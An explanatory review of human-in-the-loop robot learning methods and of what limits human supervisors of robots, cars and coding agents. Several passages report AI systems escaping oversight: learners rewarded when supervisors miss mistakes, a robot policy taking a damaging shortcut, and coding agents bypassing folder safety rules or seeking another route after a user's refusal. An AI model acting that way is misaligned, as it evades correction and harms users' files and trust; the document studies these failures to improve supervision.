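The moment of takeover can be a training signal even if the learner ignores what the supervisor does next. In *RLIF* (2024), Luo, Dong and colleagues give the learner a reward of −1 when a takeover begins and 0 otherwise, then train it with off-policy reinforcement learning. With a discount factor of 0.9, an action that leads to a takeover penalty two steps later has a value of −0.81. An action that leads to no takeover has a value of 0, so the learner comes to prefer it.

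RLIF lets the learner surpass an imperfect supervisor. Suppose a supervisor reliably notices tilted plugs but straightens them clumsily. HG-DAgger would copy the clumsy correction, whereas RLIF can learn to keep the plug upright so that no correction is needed. The supervisor only has to recognise a problem, which is often easier than fixing it. Luo, Dong and colleagues found that RLIF strongly outperformed methods like DAgger, especially when the supervisor's corrections were poor.

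A learner penalized for takeovers tries to avoid them, so what it learns depends on how well the supervisor decides when to step in. If nobody takes over from an idle robot, standing still earns the best possible score. Mistakes that the supervisor can't see also go unpenalized. Later systems usually combine the takeover penalty with a reward for completing the task.

### HIL-SERL

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system that combines demonstrations, live corrections and a task reward to train robot arms on real hardware using camera images.

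Before training, an operator drives the robot to collect about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, which takes around five minutes. A classifier is trained on these examples to output a reward of 1 when the task is complete and 0 otherwise. The operator then records 20 to 30 demonstrations, which are stored in a demonstration buffer.

The robot now starts practising. At any step, the operator can replace its action using a 3D mouse. The robot's own steps go into a second buffer, while the operator's steps go into both. Each update draws half its data from each buffer, so human examples stay prominent as the robot's own experience accumulates. If the demonstration buffer holds 2,500 steps and the second buffer holds 50,000, an update is 20 times as likely to use a particular demonstration step as one particular step of the robot's own.

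Because the algorithm is off-policy, it can learn from the operator's actions without treating them as correct. The Q-values of those actions depend on what followed, so the policy moves away from them if it finds something better. Discounting also favours speed, which encourages a policy that begins with slow demonstrations to become faster than the operator. With $\gamma=0.98$, a reward of 1 for completing the task is worth 0.13 at the start if the task takes 100 steps, and 0.36 if it takes 50.

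In experiments by Luo and colleagues, operators intervened often at first, sometimes at length, and later made only brief corrections. The intervention rate eventually fell to zero in the plotted training runs. The researchers found that robots learned faster when the operator corrected specific mistakes and otherwise let them explore.

The main comparison was with HG-DAgger, which was trained with the same number of episodes and a similar number of interventions per episode. Both policies then ran 100 times per task without human help.

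| Task | HIL-SERL training | HG-DAgger success | HIL-SERL success | Time per run, HG-DAgger and HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% | 8.3 s and 4.8 s |
| Fit a solid-state drive | 1 hour | 79% | 100% | 6.7 s and 3.3 s |
| Pick up and insert a USB plug | 2.5 hours | 26% | 100% | 13.4 s and 6.7 s |
| Fit a car dashboard panel with two arms | 2 hours | 41% | 100% | 20.3 s and 8.8 s |
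| Pass an object between two arms | 2.5 hours | 79% | 100% | 16.1 s and 13.6 s |
| Fit a timing belt with two arms | 6 hours | 2% | 100% | 9.1 s and 7.2 s |

The other tasks included assembling an IKEA shelf, flipping an object in a pan, and whipping a block out of a Jenga tower. HIL-SERL succeeded in every test run on every task. Even so, 100 successes in 100 runs are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 3 percent.

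Luo and colleagues report an average success rate of 49.7 percent for imitation, but this includes the Jenga and pan tasks, where they used ordinary imitation because live corrections were impractical. On the ten tasks with corrections, HG-DAgger averaged 54.2 percent. Because human effort was equal, the comparison is a fair test of how well each method uses a teacher's time. HIL-SERL probably did better mainly because it also learned from the robot's own successes and failures, which HG-DAgger does not use.

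In further tests, live corrections mattered for some tasks but not others. When the robot had 200 demonstrations but no corrections, success fell to 48 percent for the memory card and zero for the dashboard panel. It stayed at 100 percent for the pan, where a person could hardly correct a flip in mid-air. With neither demonstrations nor corrections, the robot learned none of these three tasks.

HIL-SERL has performed worse when other groups used it as a baseline. It inserted a memory card 85 percent of the time in one 2026 comparison, and in another its success rate did not exceed 16.7 percent on any of five tasks. These groups used different robots, tasks, operators and training times, and all were testing their own improvements. Still, the results suggest that 100 percent success depends on careful setup and skilled supervision as well as the algorithm.

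### Credit for a rescue

Luo and colleagues advise against repeatedly taking over for long stretches that end in success, because this makes Q-values too high. Suppose a robot tilts a plug, and the supervisor takes over and completes the insertion ten steps after the mistake. With $\gamma=0.97$, the success can give the mistake a value of $0.97^{10}=0.74$. That value is correct if the learner can perform the same rescue, but too high if only the supervisor can, in which case the learner may keep tilting the plug.

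Deciding which earlier actions deserve credit or blame for a result is called credit assignment. The simplest way to assign blame for a takeover is to penalise the steps just before it. *Res-HIL* (Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues, 2026) subtracts 0.05 from the reward for the last step, 0.03 for the one before and 0.018 for the one before that. These penalties are tiny compared with the reward of 10 for success, but they made a large difference on an easy peg-in-hole task. The full system reached 100 percent success after 8 minutes of training. Without the penalties, it was at 92 percent after 30 minutes and still needed regular help.

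A fixed window may penalize good steps or miss an earlier mistake. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tries to find the faulty steps. Its system, PACT, trains a model on the demonstrations to estimate how much of the task is complete. When this estimate drops before a takeover, PACT marks the steps from the drop until progress resumes, or until the takeover if it doesn't.

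PACT then compares two Q-values at the moment of takeover, one for the human's action $a_H$ and one for the action the policy would take, $a_\pi$. If the policy's action has the higher value, the estimates contradict the supervisor's preference. The size of the contradiction is

$$\Delta=\max\{Q(s,a_\pi)-Q(s,a_H),\,0\}.$$

PACT calculates how much the value of the policy's action exceeds that of the human's action, and subtracts this difference from the training targets of the marked steps. It subtracts the full amount for the last step and less for earlier ones. For example, if the policy's action has a value of 0.7 and the human's 0.5, the target for the last marked step falls by 0.2. PACT also moves the policy directly towards the human's action and away from the rejected one.

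On five real-robot tasks, PACT averaged 82.5 percent success, compared with 58.0 percent for HIL-SERL. It also reduced the intervention rate from 47.1 to 32.3 percent and average training time from 81 to 63 minutes. Success improved most on the hardest task, an assembly, rising from 10.0 to 62.5 percent.

PACT makes no correction if the human's action already has the higher value, even when both values are badly wrong. *ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a second value network to estimate the value of good behaviour separately. This network learns from successful human experience and from failures that the operator has marked as unrecoverable, and it supplies a reference action and its value. A penalty applies if the main network gives the reference action a lower value, but not if it gives a higher one. A further penalty pushes the values of up to ten robot actions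 before each takeover below that of the reference action.

ReF-HIL also puts a "fence" around actions similar to those people have taken. Outside the fence, the system sets an action's value below that of the reference action and reduces it further with distance. Inside, the learner can choose the highest-valued action, with no penalty for differing from the human.

On five tasks, including unscrewing a bottle cap and routing a cable with two branches, ReF-HIL reached final success rates of 91.7 to 100 percent, compared with 5.0 to 86.7 percent for HG-DAgger and 0 to 16.7 percent for HIL-SERL. ReF-HIL first reached 90 percent after 18 to 63 minutes of active training. On the cable task, removing the reference values cut success from 95.0 to 46.7 percent, while removing the fence, which restricts the robot to human-like actions, cut it to 76.7 percent. On a gear-assembly task, removing the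 fence raised success from 95 to 100 percent, so the restriction isn't always useful.

### Late and inconsistent takeovers

These remedies assume that a takeover comes soon after the mistake. In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this with 100 videos of robots failing at 52 tasks. Two people watched each video five times and marked when they would step in. More than half of the marks differed by over a third of a second between the same person's viewings of a video. For one person, 13 percent differed by more than 3.3 seconds. The viewers were not controlling a robot, so their timing might differ in real training.

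If a robot acts ten times a second, a takeover that comes one second late puts the penalty about ten steps after the mistake. Reinforcement learning can pass the penalty back to the mistake, but it also lowers the value of the harmless steps in between. Inconsistent takeovers can also hide risk. If the same action leads to success worth 10 half the time and a takeover worth −1 the other half, its average value is 4.5.

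GAINS estimates a range of possible total rewards for each action instead of a single average. During training, it discards the highest estimates, which are the most likely to be too optimistic. When choosing an action, it compares several candidates by the average of their worst outcomes, in one example the lowest 70 percent. Suppose a fast action has a 60 percent chance of earning 10 and a 40 percent chance of earning −1, while a slower one always earns 5. The fast action has the higher overall average, 5.6 against 5, but it averages only 3.7 over the lowest 70 percent of its outcomes, so GAINS picks the slower one.

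On a simulated task of arranging boxes, GAINS succeeded in 94 percent of attempts, 44 percentage points more than RLIF and 67 more than HIL-SERL. Without its cautious choice of actions, its success rate fell by 13.4 points and there were 28 more safety violations on average during training. People decided when to take over, but trained programs made the corrections. On this task and the other one where GAINS did clearly better, the correcting program had also been trained with GAINS. The same program corrected every method, but its corrections may have suited GAINS best.

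On two real robots, GAINS exceeded a 90 percent success rate within 35 to 60 minutes and finished tasks faster than the human demonstrations. RLIF did poorly at inserting a USB plug. Zhang and colleagues think this was because the operator's view was partly blocked, which made takeovers late or inaccurate.

### When to stop imitating

Even well-timed corrections can hold a learner back if it keeps copying them after finding something better. Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, address this with a "preference gate", a number that sets how strongly the policy moves towards the human's action and away from the rejected one. In states where a takeover occurred, the gate's target is

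$$\beta(s)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(Q(s,a_H)-Q(s,a_\pi))}}.$$

$\beta$ is 0.5 when the two actions have equal values, higher when the human's action is better, and lower when the policy's action is better. In states without takeovers, training pushes the gate towards zero, so the policy follows the task reward there.

The gate weakens imitation but doesn't switch it off. The reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, so the two Q-values should differ by at most about 1, apart from the algorithm's bonus for varied behaviour. If they differ by 1 in the policy's favour, $\beta$ is still 0.27.

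After training, OHP-RL pressed a bell in every test run, pushed a ball to a target in 70 percent and moved a sandbag in 68 percent. HIL-SERL scored 98, 36 and 16 percent on the same tasks. When Mo and colleagues fixed the gate at 0.5, success on the bell task fell to 76 percent, although the learned gate also averaged about 0.5, so the benefit came from varying the gate from state to state. The learned gate was highest close to the bell, where approaching from the side could knock the bell over.

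Mo and colleagues also tested cruder corrections on the sandbag task, in which the operator moved the arm out of danger but no closer to the goal. OHP-RL's success rate fell from 68 to 52 percent. The success rate of SiLRI, which relies more on imitating corrections, fell from 66 to 30 percent. Learning from the operator's preference is therefore less sensitive to how the operator corrects the arm.

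Imitation is still valuable early on but can become harmful later. In the peg task, Res-HIL reached only 20 percent success when it didn't imitate human corrections. When Luo, Wang and colleagues added an imitation penalty inside ReF-HIL's fence, success on the cable task was 45 percent after about 70 minutes, compared with 90 percent without the penalty. Each result comes from a single task, and the cable comparison from one training run per version, but together they support using imitation to get started and then relaxing it.

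### Automating the teacher

Better use of each takeover still leaves a person supervising the whole training run. Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, automate many of the takeovers themselves. Their system predicts what the next camera image will contain and estimates how valuable that situation would be. It then computes a risk from the last $K$ steps:

$$R_t=(1-V_t)\sum_{i=0}^{K-1}\gamma_r^{\,i}\,(\epsilon-\Delta V_{t-i}).$$

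Here $V_t$ is the current value, $\Delta V$ is its change at each step, $\epsilon$ is the expected progress per step, and $\gamma_r$ gives less weight to older steps. Suppose the expected progress is 0.02 and the value has not changed for five steps. Ignoring the weights, the total shortfall is 0.1. The risk is 0.06 if the robot is stuck at a value of 0.4, but only 0.01 at 0.9, where the task is nearly complete. A brief dip while the gripper makes contact has little effect if the value soon recovers.

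When the risk is high enough, UniIntervene searches its memory for a similar failure. It finds a good state that the robot reached later in that run, and a recovery policy moves the arm towards it. The memory comes from earlier runs in which humans intervened, so the system reuses past human work as well as reducing new work.

UniIntervene averaged 88 percent success across five real tasks, compared with 81 percent for HIL-SERL, and cut the human intervention rate from 34.3 to 14.6 percent. The success figures come from 100 test runs per method, so a difference of seven runs could be due to chance. The drop in the intervention rate is much clearer, since it appeared on all five tasks.

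Liu et al. built AutoSERL, which needs only one demonstration and no live teacher. If the robot strays more than 2 centimetres from the demonstrated path, AutoSERL moves it back to a nearby point further along. If the robot gets stuck near the object, AutoSERL moves it to a safe point and replays the next part of the demonstration. Once the robot completes a task with fewer than ten interventions, AutoSERL permanently stops intervening. On a drawer-opening task, performance eventually declined when the interventions continued.

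AutoSERL succeeded in all 50 test runs on each of six tasks after 8 to 45 minutes of training. HIL-SERL took 6 to 70 minutes to reach the same result. AutoSERL was faster on three tasks, slower on one and equal on two. On plug insertion, the learned policy took 54 steps, compared with 99 in its demonstration. People still had to label each success by hand, and the objects always started in the same place in these comparisons.

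A single demonstration can't cover every failure. *UniIntervene++* reports that AutoSERL averaged a 73.67 percent success rate in tests and needed a person to control 14.29 percent of training steps. In one run, the gripper closed without catching a ring. AutoSERL returned the arm to the demonstrated path but didn't reopen the gripper, so the arm continued without the ring.

UniIntervene++ cut human control to 0.77 percent of steps and averaged 89.67 percent success, but two automatic helpers controlled more than half of the training steps. One follows a demonstration, and the other carries out a task plan of movements and gripper actions. Without the task plan, the robot learned neither of the two tasks tested. Much of the reduction in human control therefore comes from knowledge that people put into the system beforehand.

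### What safety role remains

In UniIntervene++, human takeovers occurred mainly early in training, when the immature policy sometimes entered unsafe states. Handling these states takes much less work than routine correction, but the automatic helpers are not designed to do it. UniIntervene detects a lack of progress, so it can miss a robot that is making good progress while doing something dangerous.

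In one of Res-HIL's experiments, the task was to insert a lid into an opening one edge at a time, because pushing it straight through could damage the parts. HIL-SERL sometimes learned to push it straight through. Its success rate was 84 percent with those runs counted as failures, and would have been 100 percent if they had counted as successes. A system that measures progress towards getting the lid in could rate the shortcut as an efficient solution. Someone has to know that it may damage the parts and either stop it or change the definition of success.

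A falling intervention rate is also weak evidence of safety. The rate falls when the robot improves, but also when the supervisor gets tired, becomes more tolerant or can't see the mistakes. Training that penalises takeovers makes this worse, because the learner escapes the penalty both when it avoids a mistake and when the supervisor misses one. Most of these studies measure final success without human help, which shows whether the robot can do the task but doesn't show damage or near misses unless the test counts them.

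The supervisor is therefore left to recognise rare dangers and judge whether apparent successes are acceptable. A supervisor who takes 0.77 percent of the steps in an hour of training is at the controls for about 28 seconds, but has to watch for the whole hour because nobody knows in advance when those seconds will come.

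## What limits the human supervisor

A supervisor who takes the controls for only 28 seconds in an hour can still have a harder job than someone who does the whole task by hand. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains that designers automate the parts of a task they can specify and leave the rest to the operator, who has to watch the machine and take over when it fails. As the machine improves, failures become rarer, so the operator gets less practice and has less reason to keep watching. The remaining failures are also the unusual ones, which require more skill than ordinary operation.

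Suppose a machine fails ten times a week. Nine failures are easy, and the supervisor corrects 95 percent of these. The tenth is hard, and the supervisor corrects 60 percent of such failures. On average, 0.85 failures a week go uncorrected. An upgrade then removes all the easy ones. If the supervisor stays just as skilled, the average falls to 0.4. But if lack of practice lowers the success rate on hard failures to 30 percent, the average falls only to 0.7. In that case, the upgrade has removed 90 percent of failures but reduced uncorrected failures by less than a fifth.

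A supervisor has to notice a problem, understand it, decide whether to intervene, act, and later hand control back. People can fail at any of these stages, and a fix for one can make another worse.

### Noticing a rare failure

Bainbridge, citing vigilance experiments by Mackworth (1950), concludes that even a highly motivated person can't effectively watch a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge therefore assigns the watching to automatic alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm stops working.

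Much of the recent evidence on supervision comes from coding agents, programs that use a language model to edit files and run commands on a person's behalf. Many of them ask for permission before they act. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each received one request to run a clearly dangerous command during a session. Only 13.6 percent refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in the session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more requests. Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, used this result to justify replacing most requests with an automated check. The testers were not working on their own projects, and people with more to lose may be more careful.

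People also check a machine less when it has been reliable, a tendency researchers call complacency. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular AI users, one of whom said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

Checking less can be a sensible use of time. Suppose a check takes 30 seconds and always finds an error that would otherwise take an hour to repair. If one result in 50 is wrong, each check saves an average of 72 seconds of repairs, so it is worthwhile. If one in 500 is wrong, it saves only about 7 seconds and isn't. But checking less is dangerous if the rare error could wipe out a database.

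Automation bias is the related tendency to accept a machine's answer instead of looking for independent evidence. Dissanayake and colleagues tested 36 programmers on six tasks each, with a coding agent that wrote the first version of the code. In two of the tasks, the code contained a silent defect, meaning one that the automatic checks did not detect. The programmers had been warned that the checks covered only basic functions, but they fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. In 79 percent of the cases they did not fix, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

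A visible failure made participants more careful, but apparently not for long. Right after a task in which the checks failed, they fixed 12 of 24 silent defects. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed only 1 of 11. These numbers are small, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty. Feedback may have had a more lasting effect. After participants saw how their first three solutions performed, the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28 to 51 percent, though practice could explain part of the increase.

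Dissanayake and colleagues also looked for physical signs of poor oversight that a system could use to warn people. Neither eye movements nor heart and breathing measurements reliably distinguished successful checks from unsuccessful ones. Time was a better guide, as participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. They also spent a larger share of the time not typing when they succeeded, 62 percent compared with 43 percent. An attention monitor that treats a pause in typing as a lapse could therefore interrupt people who are thinking hard.

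### Understanding what went wrong

An alarm can attract a supervisor's attention without giving much information about the fault. To take over, the supervisor needs situation awareness, which is a grasp of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Bainbridge notes that operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A supervisor who has to take over suddenly has no time to do this.

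An automatic controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a tank leaks slowly, the controller may keep opening the inlet valve, so the level looks normal until the valve can't open any further. Bainbridge recommends that automatic systems also monitor unusual changes and fail in obvious ways.

Programmers face a similar problem with code they didn't write. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Most said that agents reduced their workload, but 59 percent found it very or extremely demanding to understand and review such code. Almost as many said the same about keeping track of changes across files, sessions or agents.

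Supervisors can also misunderstand their own controls. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (Yan, 2026) reconstructed 30 incidents that users of coding agents had reported publicly. In 17 of them, a control existed but the user couldn't see what it covered or which part of the agent enforced it. One user had written safety rules for a folder, but the agent loaded them only when it opened files with a particular tool. It edited the files another way, and a corrupted file reached the backups before anyone noticed. Yan chose incidents with detailed records, so the count does not show how common such failures are.

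More information doesn't always help the supervisor. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied people who watched for manipulative features, such as hidden terms, while agents operated websites. Human oversight improved results, mainly because people stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected. But the screen showed the agent's written plan beside its live actions, and eight participants described switching between the two and often missing actions as a result. The display also increased their mental load.

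Showing supervisors exactly what has changed may be more useful. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected diffs (the lines an agent has added or removed) were less likely to approve four kinds of risky action without close review, including reading secret files and running destructive commands. The survey can't show that the diffs made them more careful, since careful people may be more likely to inspect diffs.

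### Deciding whether to step in

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission requests but reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents. Most permission requests probably concern harmless commands that a perfect reviewer would also approve, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

Developers' own accounts are clearer evidence. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64 percent said they often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. The figure was 61 percent among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, not significantly lower than the 67 percent among other developers. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 percent often approved actions without close review, compared with 43 percent of the rest. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues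 adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) concludes from a study of software practitioners that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to get on with the work. A system that treats a long run of approvals as a sign of trust could therefore give itself more freedom just as its supervisor stops paying attention.

People pay less attention to each request when there are too many, a problem known as alert fatigue. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two guards, programs that choose which of an agent's actions a person must review. One sends five actions a day and the other sends 500. Suppose the agent attempts four dangerous actions a day. The first guard sends three of them to a reviewer who has time to think and stops 90 percent, or 2.7 on average. The second sends all four, but its reviewer is clicking through hundreds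 of requests and stops 10 percent, or 0.4 on average, so the guard that sends more actions is less safe.

Some users turn off approval requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the agent's actions were approved automatically. In 31, the request gave too little information about what the command would do. For example, a request to run a setup script may look routine, but approving it allows any code inside the script to run.

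Anthropic's remedy is an automated check that blocks risky commands. It blocked 89.0 percent of the dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers. The testers had caught 6 of the 116 it missed, so combining both would have raised the total only to 89.6 percent. The check did worse on real cases. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that it missed 17 percent of 52 actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, though it wrongly blocked only 0.4 percent of ordinary actions. Anthropic says the check should not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

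### Acting in time

A supervisor who decides to step in may have little time left to act. Researchers have studied this most closely in automated driving. Takeover time usually runs from the car's request, or from the event that requires action, to the driver's first deliberate use of the steering wheel or brake. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, almost all of them in simulators. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reports that the average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, and that the averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. At 100 km/h, a car travels 76 metres in 2.72 seconds and 550 metres in 19.79 seconds.

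Much of this range depends on the situation. The slowest average came from an experiment in which drivers had a 60-second countdown, so they had little reason to hurry. In another experiment, drivers who had to brake for a bright red stop sign took 0.87 seconds. Zhang and colleagues found that takeovers were slower when drivers were using a handheld device or doing another task that required them to look away from the road. They found no consistent effect of age.

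Drivers also respond faster when the time budget is shorter, meaning the time between the takeover request and the point at which the automation reaches its limit. Zhang and colleagues cite Eriksson and Stanton's earlier review of 25 studies, which gave average response times for the four most common time budgets.

| Time budget | Average takeover time | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 1.14 s | 1.86 s |
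| 4 s | 2.05 s | 1.95 s |
| 6 s | 2.69 s | 3.31 s |
| 7 s | 3.04 s | 3.96 s |

A driver can respond quickly to a takeover request and still respond badly. Many studies count a takeover as complete once the steering wheel has turned more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal has moved more than 10 percent, and a driver can do either without understanding the traffic. Liang and colleagues report that drivers given little time to take over can overreact and control the car poorly. More time improves performance up to a point, but drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm. Zhang and colleagues discuss an earlier review that judged less than 7 seconds too short for a fully distracted driver, and another that considered 10 seconds adequate.

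Designers can't plan for the average driver alone, because takeover times are right-skewed, with a minority of drivers taking much longer than the rest. Results from simulators may also not carry over to the road. Liang and colleagues calculated an average takeover time of only 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers. Takeover times don't give crash rates, which have to come from road records.

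In the analysis by Zhang and colleagues, drivers consistently took over faster when the request included sound or vibration than when it was only visual. Drivers who had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment were also consistently faster, but this benefit of practice may not last for months without another takeover.

Manual skill declines without use. According to Bainbridge, an experienced plant operator can move a process smoothly to a new setting with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one makes it swing above and below the target. After a long period of only monitoring, an experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one. The operator then can't easily tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault or from their own clumsy correction. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed a user who noticed a similar decline in programming skill after generating everything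 with AI.

Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short period each shift, or giving them regular simulator practice. Bainbridge bases these proposals on an argument about how people keep skills and doesn't measure how much practice is enough. A simulator also can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so training has to teach general strategies as well as specific responses. The most reliable machines may therefore need the greatest investment in training. Bainbridge says the response should be automatic if a failure develops within seconds, and that nobody should build the plant if this isn't possible and the harm would be unacceptable.

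### Handing control back

After an intervention, the supervisor has to judge whether the machine can safely continue. In robot training, the machine can handle part of that judgment, as in ThriftyDAgger. A person supervising a coding agent may have to inspect files and logs to find out what state the work is in.

In the incidents Yan studied, no report described anyone noticing the problem before the agent began the harmful action. In 16 of the 30 cases, people noticed only after damage had occurred. Stopping the agent often prevented its next step but left the work in a state that the person couldn't trust. In one case, resuming a task displayed an old history as if it were current. Yan recommends that agents show the result of a stop and make clear which state a recovery restores, but did not test whether these changes help.

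Refusing a request may not end the problem either. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents often look for another way to finish the task after a refusal. This is useful if the user objected only to a particular file or command, but if the user objected to the purpose of the action, the agent may still pursue that purpose in a different way.

Claude Code's automated check returns approval to the person after it blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. The person, who may not have reviewed anything for hours, then has to take over reviewing an agent that has repeatedly attempted actions judged risky. Bainbridge warned about this situation, in which the supervisor knows least about the recent work when their judgement is most needed.

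### Novices and experts

Experienced users give agents more freedom but also interrupt them more often. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports usage figures from Anthropic. New users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with more than 40 percent among users with around 750 sessions. Interruptions rose with experience from about 5 to 9 percent of turns, the stretches of work between a user's messages. Users most often interrupted to add missing technical information or correct the agent (32 percent of cases). Experienced users seem to supervise the agent as it works instead of approving its actions in advance, but these figures don't measure whether they step in at the right moments.

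Knowledge of the task seems to matter more than experience with AI agents. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, Python beginners fixed 17 percent of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The experiment included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

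Experts also recover better from trouble. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, using a language model to rate each user's expertise at the task. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 15 percent of experts' sessions and 4 percent of novices' ended in success with firm evidence, such as passing tests. Novices gave up without producing any code in 19 percent of these sessions, compared with 5 to 7 percent for everyone else. The expertise rating depended partly on whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user, so handling trouble well could itself have raised a user's rating.

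### How many robots one person can supervise

The number of robots that one operator can supervise depends on how long each can work alone and how long it needs the operator's attention. A simple upper limit is

$$N=\frac{t_{\text{alone}}+t_{\text{help}}}{t_{\text{help}}}.$$

If each robot works alone for 50 seconds and then needs help for 10, one operator can supervise at most six. But an operator who switches to a robot first has to find out where it is and what went wrong. If this adds 20 seconds, each robot needs the operator for 30 of every 80 seconds, and the limit falls to two. Even these limits assume that the robots need help at different times, because when several need it at once, all but one have to wait.

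Robinson and colleagues cite earlier research that found operators can often directly control only one robot at a time in complex tasks, but can handle four to eight semi-autonomous ones. Beyond the operator's limit, the whole team performs worse. In the *HELP* system, two people oversee twelve robots, or six each, which is within that range. Robinson and colleagues also cite findings that human operators contribute to more than half of robot failures, so more human attention does not always make a robot more reliable.

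One remedy is to send the operator less information. Learned alerts reduced the workload of the people supervising the Spot robot, and the underground search team that Robinson and colleagues studied filtered its robots' reports. The team's object detectors produced many false alarms because they had to work in unfamiliar places. In the final competition, the robots tracked each detected object's position and used the tracks to send the operator far fewer candidates, without making the detectors less sensitive. The team tied for the top score and came second on the tie-break, but that result does not show how much the filter contributed.

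Developers of software agents limit the supervisor's task in a similar way. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems, 68 percent of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. It also describes READY, a method for measuring how much human oversight a system needs. Two systems differed by only 0.3 percentage points in accuracy without help, but to reach the same reliability, one needed people to review 39.2 percent of its work and the other 29.6 percent.

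## Experiments that compare teams with machines alone

A supervisor prevents some of a machine's errors but adds others by interfering when the machine was right. Suppose the machine errs on a share $p$ of its actions. The supervisor catches a share $c$ of these errors and spoils a share $f$ of the correct actions. If all errors do equal harm, the team's error rate is

$$p(1-c)+(1-p)f.$$

The table applies this to two machines, with $f$ at 0.1 percent for both. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from an experiment.

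| Errors per 100,000 actions | $p$ = 1%, $c$ = 0.8 | $p$ = 0.1%, $c$ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 1,000 | 100 |
| Machine errors the supervisor misses | 200 | 50 |
| Errors the supervisor adds | 99 | 100 |
| Team | 299 (about 0.3%) | 150 (0.15%) |

The supervisor makes the first machine much safer and the second one less safe. People get worse at noticing errors as errors become rare, so the catch rate is lower for the second machine. But the lower catch rate isn't the main problem, because even at a rate of 0.8 the second team would make 120 errors, compared with 100 for the machine alone.

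The team does better than the machine only if $pc$ is greater than $(1-p)f$. With $c = 0.8$ and $f$ = 0.1 percent, the machine has to err more than about once in 800 actions for supervision to help. This threshold falls if spoiling a correct action does less harm than missing an error. If a spoiled action does a tenth of the harm, the second team's total equals 60 machine errors, and supervision becomes worthwhile again. Refusing a coding agent's harmless command does little harm, but grabbing the wheel of a fast car for no reason can cause a crash.

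To find out whether a person improves or worsens the machine's performance, experimenters have to test the machine both with and without the person. Many experiments compare the team only with an unassisted person. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) call an improvement on that person "human augmentation" and reserve "synergy" for teams that do better than both the person alone and the AI alone. Augmentation is a reasonable goal where law or ethics rules out full automation, but evidence of it doesn't show whether removing the person would make the system safer.

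### Search robots with and without an operator

Robinson and colleagues made this comparison with the underground search team's robots. They report on 16 field missions totalling 10 hours. Four were hour-long missions in natural caves, all with an operator. According to the logs, operators drove the robots by hand only 3.6 percent of the time, which suggested that the robots might manage alone. The other 12 missions, each half an hour long, tested whether they could.

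Two expert operators took part, each with about 100 hours of experience. On each of three days, the researchers laid out a new outdoor course with 16 hidden objects, such as ropes, helmets and a mannequin. Each operator first ran a mission with full control of three or four robots, then watched the robots explore the same course autonomously. A find counted if the report named the right object and placed it within 5 metres of its true position.

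In the autonomous missions, the operator still had to confirm each find but could not correct a wrong label or position. "Full autonomy" therefore applies to the robots' exploration but not their reporting.

| Six missions in each condition | With an operator | Without an operator |
|---|---|---|
| Objects found, out of 96 | 90 | 81 |
| Ground covered | 17,714 m² | 15,937 m² |
| Distance travelled | 9,455 m | 8,324 m |
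| Average time to first detection | 2 min 24 s | 3 min 2 s |
| Average time from a detection to the operator's review | 1 min 43 s | 1 min 8 s |
| Safety events | 2 | 3 |

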